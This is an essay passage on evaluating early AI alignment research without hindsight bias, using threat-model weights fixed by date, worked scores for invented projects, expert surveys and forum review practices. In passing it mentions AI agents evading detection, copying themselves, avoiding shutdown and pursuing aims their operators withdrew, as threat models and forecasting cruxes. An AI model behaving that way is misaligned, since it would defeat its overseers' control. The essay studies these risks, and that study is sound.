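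Later verdicts on early alignment research often merged two questions that Laudan's distinction separates. The first, about acceptance, is whether advanced AI would be an explicit utility maximizer. The second, about pursuit, is whether a few people should have spent a decade studying such agents, and the answer could be yes even if the forecast was poor. MIRI does not do especially well on Laudan's own test, however, because Open Philanthropy's reviewers thought in 2016 that its progress had been limited.

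An approach can also be worth pursuing because few people are working on it. Suppose one approach to alignment has a 70% chance of being the right one and already has a hundred researchers, while another has a 20% chance and has none. If the first approach is right, one more researcher might raise its chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. If the second is right, its first researcher might raise its chance by 5 points. The expected gain is then 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 points from joining the first approach and 0.2 × 5 = 1 point from joining the second. The second approach's advantage depends on the 5-point estimate, and it disappears if the problem is too hard for a small group to make any progress, as some critics of agent foundations believe.

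### When success leaves nothing to see

The American studies traced missiles and video recorders back to the research behind them. Safety research aims to prevent an event, so its greatest success might be a decade without that event, leaving a similar study with nothing to trace back.

Halving the risk of an AI catastrophe would be a major achievement, but a decade without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that a research programme had done so. Suppose a programme cuts the ten-year risk from 10% to 5% if it works, and a judge initially thinks it equally likely to work or to be useless. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 95% if the programme works and 90% if it doesn't, so seeing those years pass safely raises her confidence that it works only from 50% to about 51%. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, lowering her confidence from 50% to about 33%.

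A successful warning can look mistaken in hindsight. If developers avoided a dangerous design because researchers had explained the danger, later readers would find a literature about machines that nobody built. There is little sign that this explains why language models came before explicit maximizers, since developers seem to have chosen language models because they worked. Still, a mismatch between a warning and later technology doesn't always count against the warning. This possibility also gives researchers an excuse whenever a predicted harm doesn't occur, because they can always claim to have prevented it. Evidence for such a claim should include a specific decision that changed because of the warning, and preferably a document from the time showing why.

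Smaller events are easier to study. Investigators could collect cases in which a safeguard stopped an AI agent from doing something harmful, and trace the ideas behind each safeguard to their origins, as Isenson's teams did with missile parts. Unlike Isenson, who left out failures, they would need to include cases where safeguards failed. They would also have to assume that the attempts people catch resemble the ones that could cause a catastrophe, but a system capable of causing one might be much better at avoiding notice.

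## Scoring past research without using today's risk picture as the standard

The reviewer who prefers the text filter in 2022 and the off switch in 2026 is comparing two proposals from 2014 by the dangers of her own day. She could instead compare them by the dangers that people had reason to expect in 2014. The calculation is an expected value, as in the paperclip factory example, and it takes six steps:

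1. Fix the date of judgment, normally the date when somebody chose the project or paid for it. A ten-year programme needs several dates, because each decision to continue drew on new evidence.
2. List the threat models that informed people took seriously at that date, including any that the researchers themselves rejected.
3. Give each threat model the probability that the evidence of the time supported. These weights add up to 1.
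4. Estimate how much the project would help under each threat model, allowing for the chance of success that people could then see.
5. Multiply each value by its weight, add up the results, and do the same for the other projects that the same people or money could have supported.
6. Report separately how well the researchers carried out the work.

For a project *R* judged at date *t*, the score is

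$$S_t(R)=\sum_i w_i(t)\,v_i(R)$$

where *w<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) is the weight of threat model *i* at that date and *v<sub>i</sub>*(*R*) is the project's value if that threat model is right. Threat-model drift changes the weights and leaves the values alone.

### Two invented projects

Suppose people in 2016 thought advanced AI might be an explicit optimizer, a trained network without stable goals, or a trained agent with learned goals. Project P studies how to make a goal-driven agent accept shutdown. It is worth 10 points if AI turns out to be the explicit optimizer, 1 if it is the network without stable goals, and 5 if it is the trained agent. Project Q studies how to keep a network following instructions in unfamiliar conditions, and is worth 1, 6 and 4 points in the same three cases. If the evidence available in 2016 supported weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for these cases, P scores 0.3 × 10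 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.9.

| Date of the weights | Explicit optimizer | Network without stable goals | Agent with learned goals | Score of P | Score of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 2022 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 1.5 | 5.74 |
| 2026 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 3.85 | 4.55 |

Neither project changed between the rows. Whether P was a good choice in 2016 should be judged by the 2016 weights, and by those weights it was. A funder allocating new money in 2026 should use the 2026 weights and choose Q. Q still scores higher in 2026, although P's score has more than doubled since 2022 and that rise could be mistaken for vindication.

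The example also shows why execution should be scored separately. Suppose reviewers in 2016 expected P's team to deliver three results and it delivered one. Multiplying P's score by a third would give about 1.6, almost the same as the 1.5 it gets from the 2022 weights. A reader who saw only the final score couldn't tell whether the team had worked badly or the technology had changed.

### When the choice was a mistake at the time

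A research choice can still be a mistake when judged by the information available at the time. If the evidence in 2016 supported weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, P scores 3.5 and Q scores 4.7. In that case, choosing P was already a mistake in 2016, and no later incident with AI agents can change that. This is true even though its researchers sincerely believed in weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, because the weights should reflect the evidence, not the researchers' confidence.

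If a critic and a defender of P both give trained agents a weight of 0.3, P scores higher than Q only if the explicit optimizer's weight is above about 0.23. They therefore need to argue about that weight, using evidence from 2016, and can leave aside whether P was visionary or naive.

### Looking for the weights in dated records

Surveys from the period can show what researchers had reason to expect. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked several groups of experts which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Of the 170 who replied, 47.9% ticked cognitive science, 39.6% artificial neural networks and 21.3% logic-based systems. About a third ticked methods that nobody yet knew. A forecaster at the time had good reason to take neural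 networks seriously, but little reason to be sure of them.

Respondents could tick several boxes, though, and ticked nearly five on average, so these percentages are not weights. The categories don't match threat models either, since a neural network might or might not develop stable goals. The survey also predates several of deep learning's best-known successes, such as AlphaGo, so it is better evidence about choices made in 2014 than in 2016.

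A reconstruction of past expert opinion also depends on which experts it counts. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, respondents from two conferences on general AI gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 24%, while highly cited AI researchers gave it 8%. The conference respondents had thought more about the question, but they had also chosen to attend conferences about it, some of which Müller and Bostrom had organized. A reconstruction should state which experts it relies on and show whether the verdict would change with a different choice.

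Christiano's essay on prosaic AI and the comments of Open Philanthropy's advisers, both from 2016, make it hard to defend a very small weight for prosaic AI in that year. But they aren't precise enough to show whether the right weight for networks without stable goals was 0.4 or 0.5.

A language model told to ignore everything that happened after 2016 is probably not a reliable substitute for a reviewer from that year. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested this kind of instruction on economic and financial data, and the models still recalled exact figures from the period they were told to ignore. If a model's training data includes the outcome, an accurate forecast can't show whether the model reasoned well or recalled the answer. Its estimate of what experts should have believed about AI in 2016 would probably have the same problem. A model trained only on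 text from before 2016 would avoid this, but it would also have to be capable enough to weigh the arguments.

### Reviewers who know what happened next

The most serious objection is that people who reconstruct the 2016 weights know which systems developers built afterwards. A hindsight bias of the size Fischhoff found could reverse the verdict on P. Suppose a reviewer with chatbots in mind moves 0.1 of the weight from the explicit optimizer to the network without stable goals. P then scores 4.0 and Q 4.4. A reviewer with the attack on Hugging Face in mind might move the same 0.1 to the trained agent instead, and P would still lead, 4.4 to 4.2.

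When two projects are this close, a reviewer should report that she can't rank them. She can narrow the range by tying each weight to a document from the time and by recording her weights before working out which project they favour. Judging P by the weights of 2026 would let later knowledge fully into the verdict, whereas reconstructing the earlier weights lets in some of it by accident.

*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) is one of the few attempts to put numbers on past alignment grants. Sempere asked six researchers to compare the value of nine grants, including one to MIRI for retraining people to work on AI safety. He asked how valuable the grants had turned out to be, because estimating what they had been worth in expectation was more complicated and open to hindsight bias. That is a reasonable way to assess what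 the money achieved, but it can't show whether Open Philanthropy chose well.

Sempere's results are also a reason for caution about the values in step 4. His participants first estimated the value of grants in two ways, by comparing pairs of grants and by building a tree of comparisons with a few reference grants. Each estimate was a range meant to be 90% certain, but the same person's two ranges for the same grant often didn't overlap. After an hour's discussion the participants mostly agreed, perhaps because they had learned from one another or perhaps because of social pressure. Sempere also tried estimating one grantee's effect on existential risk by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. When he replaced his single numbers with ranges, and revised one of them along the way, the answer grew about sixfold. Real scores are unlikely to be as exact as the decimals in the example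 of P and Q, which are there to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

His write-up suggests that relative values, such as "grant A was worth three times grant B", may hold up better than absolute ones when people change what they care about. If everyone decides that the future is ten times as valuable as they had thought, A is still worth three times B, because both values grow by the same factor. But relative values don't protect against threat-model drift, since P's value falls from 1.26 times Q's in 2016 to 0.26 times in 2022.

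### Scenarios invented as excuses

Another worry is that a defender can justify any project by naming a future in which it would have been useful. Project R, for example, would have been worth 10 if advanced AI had come from scanning human brains, and nothing otherwise. But the weights on the possible futures must add up to 1, so giving more weight to brain scanning means giving less to the others. If P is worth nothing in the brain-scanning future, R scores higher than P only when that future gets a weight of at least 0.33.

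R's defender would struggle to find support for such a strong claim. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 29% of respondents selected whole brain emulation, but only as one of several approaches that might contribute. None of the highly cited researchers who replied selected it. Evidence from before 2016 is therefore enough to reject the defence, without bringing in language models.

The values assigned to a project in each scenario also need limits. A defender who can't raise a scenario's weight may instead claim that the project would have been worth 1,000 points in that scenario. The reviewer should ask how, step by step, the project would have prevented harm, and should let advocates of rival projects make equally ambitious claims.

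### Funders and the need for results

A funder may reply that research exists to produce results, and that people who answer only for their reasoning will produce little besides good reasoning. Some experiments support this. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament and found long-term benefits from holding people responsible for outcomes. *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* describes three studies in which holding people accountable for their process led to better judgments in simple tasks but not in more complex ones. According to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, managers get control from judging process and innovation from judging outcomes, and have to trade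 one against the other.

Alignment research is complex and needs innovation, so these findings count against a funder who looks only at stated reasons. But a forecasting tournament settles many questions within months, and its participants can learn from their misses. A researcher who chose a topic in 2016 based on a guess about AI in 2030 finds out only once, years later, whether the guess was right, and the answer depends mostly on other people's engineering. It makes sense to hold researchers responsible, as Step 6 does, for results that come sooner and depend more on them, such as proving the theorem they proposed or reporting that they couldn't.

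Enough results can also test a funder's probability estimates. Suppose a funder backs ten projects and gives each a 30% chance of proving useful. If the projects are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3%, so ten failures are a strong sign that the estimates were too high. If all ten depend on explicit optimizers arriving, they will tend to fail together, and ten failures are hardly more informative than one. Much early alignment research was correlated in this way, so a large number of disappointing projects is weak evidence of bad judgment.

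### Forecasts written down beforehand

If researchers record the weights they give to different threat models now, future reviewers won't have to reconstruct them. A grant application could list the threat models the applicant considered, with a probability for each, and the funder could add its own. A conditional forecast also records how much a particular piece of news would change someone's mind.

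The best example is *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. They brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with strong track records, to spend eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. The researchers asked both groups for *cruxes*, questions with an answer by 2030 that would shift their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. In one illustration, a worried participant puts the risk at 25%. She thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening, and would lower her estimate to 6.2% if it did and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. These estimates are consistent, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. In 2030, anyone can check whether she changed her estimate as much as she said she would.

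One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics said a real demonstration would influence them more than theory did, and the worried group would relax somewhat if years of progress passed without one. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The questions that mattered most to each side were also mostly different. The sceptics wanted to see evidence of lethal technologies or harmful power-seeking, while the worried group cared more about how alignment research was going.

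Debate changed the participants' estimates only slightly. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates cited something outside the project, the attention that policymakers and the public had given to AI risk since GPT-4.

Reviewers with opposed views would therefore probably not agree on the weights of 2016 either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports survey responses from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in psychology and related fields. Few had abandoned their theories. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Many came away with a better understanding of the problem, but the results may be too positive because nobody who had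 given up on a collaboration answered the survey.

If one reviewer arrives at weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 and the other at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, they can publish both sets of weights and both verdicts on P. Readers would then see that the reviewers disagree mostly about how likely explicit optimizers looked in 2016, and that both may think equally well of P's mathematics.

### LessWrong's annual review

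LessWrong, the forum that has hosted much of the argument over early alignment research, already reviews its own past posts every year, a practice it compares to peer review. Members nominate posts that are one to two years old, spend a month writing reviews, and then vote. According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, members wrote 4,826 posts in 2024 and nominated 671 of them, of which 196 received a review and a positive vote total. 363 people voted, and the top 50 posts went into a "best of" collection.

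The review shares one aim with the scoring procedure. *Are we full of bullshit?*, which announced the 2024 round, suggests that when a popular idea turns out to be wrong, members should look for "mistakes that could have been caught at the time". It also admits that the forum has few experiments that could settle its main questions.

Other features make the review less suitable for measuring drift. For the first round, *The LessWrong 2018 Review* proposed asking which posts seemed useful in retrospect and, separately, which seemed "epistemically sound". These questions roughly separate relevance from quality. By the 2024 round, members cast a single vote on how important a post was as an intellectual contribution, so a post could lose votes either because its argument was bad or because its subject had gone out of fashion.

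Each post normally gets only one review, so the timing of that review also matters. LessWrong announced its review of posts from 2021 on December 1, 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so voters judged those posts just as the public picture of AI was changing. The organizers of the first review had raised the possibility of reconsidering old posts if something like psychology's replication crisis gave them a reason to.

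The Effective Altruism Forum, a related site, used a much longer window. *Effective Altruism The First Decade Forum Review* covered everything published there before 2021. It quotes LessWrong's reason for waiting about a year, which is long enough for excitement to fade but short enough for readers to remember how a post affected them. *Decade Review update posts need 1 review to advance* adds that reviews ensure that posts are "reconsidered in the context of today" instead of advancing on their original popularity. This is a sensible way to choose what newcomers should read, but using it to judge the writers would repeat the mistake of judging P by the weights of 2022.

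A better method would be to review research after two, five and ten years, score its soundness and relevance separately each time, and keep the earlier scores. If a post on shutdown kept a steady score for soundness while its score for relevance rose and fell, that would suggest the picture of AI risk had changed. If both scores fell, the later reviewers should be able to name the error they had found. If they couldn't, their opinion of the subject had probably affected their opinion of the argument.

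Critics of the 2024 round pointed out another bias. A post needs positive votes to advance, so the process does little to find popular posts that were wrong. One commenter proposed an "anti-review" for posts that people had loved and that later proved false or confused. Another noticed that a critical review can help a post reach the final vote, because any review makes it eligible. A defender replied that readers can find overrated posts by comparing early popularity with the later results. But a post can also drop in that comparison because interest moved elsewhere. To judge early alignment research, reviewers would need to choose works at random, or at least include some that nobody would nominate as among the best.

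LessWrong has also experimented with letting people bet on the review's results. *The LessWrong Team Was Selling Dollars for 86 Cents* explains that when a post becomes popular enough, a program opens a play-money market on whether it will make the top 50. The starting probability is 14%, because about 50 of the 364 posts that were popular enough in 2024 could succeed. Many markets attracted no traders, so their probabilities stayed at 14% and didn't reflect anyone's judgment of the post. The essay's writer made easy profits by betting against obituaries and April Fools' jokes. Even a busy market would predict what voters will like in a year or two, including whatever is fashionable then. A market on a checkable claim, such as whether a proposed training method will work on a larger model, would be better evidence about research.

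### A deadline for "it may return"

Defenders of early alignment research often say that its threat model receded and may return. If they give no deadline, critics can object that no harmless system would ever count as evidence against this claim. In the invented example, a return would require the weight of the trained agent with learned goals to rise from 0.6 to about 0.72, the point at which P overtakes Q if the explicit optimizer stays at 0.05. Anyone who expects P to become the better investment should be able to say what evidence would justify that increase and by when they expect to see it.

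For example, a defender could predict in October 2026 that by the end of 2029 independent testers will find that some agents trained on tasks that take a person a month keep pursuing an aim in new sessions after their operators have withdrawn it. She would have to specify how many agents, which tests and who decides. She would also need a rule, perhaps a single extension to 2032, in case no agents have been trained on such long tasks by then or companies don't let outsiders test them. A critic should agree to the wording beforehand so that neither side can later call the test unfair.

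Finally, she should write down what she will do if the prediction fails. Suppose she promises to cut the weight of the trained agent from 0.6 to 0.3 and give the difference to the network without stable goals. P would then score 2.65 and Q 5.15, and she could no longer use the chance that P's threat model may return as a reason to recommend P. The verdict on the 2016 choice would stay the same, because nobody in 2016 could have known the result of a test in 2029.
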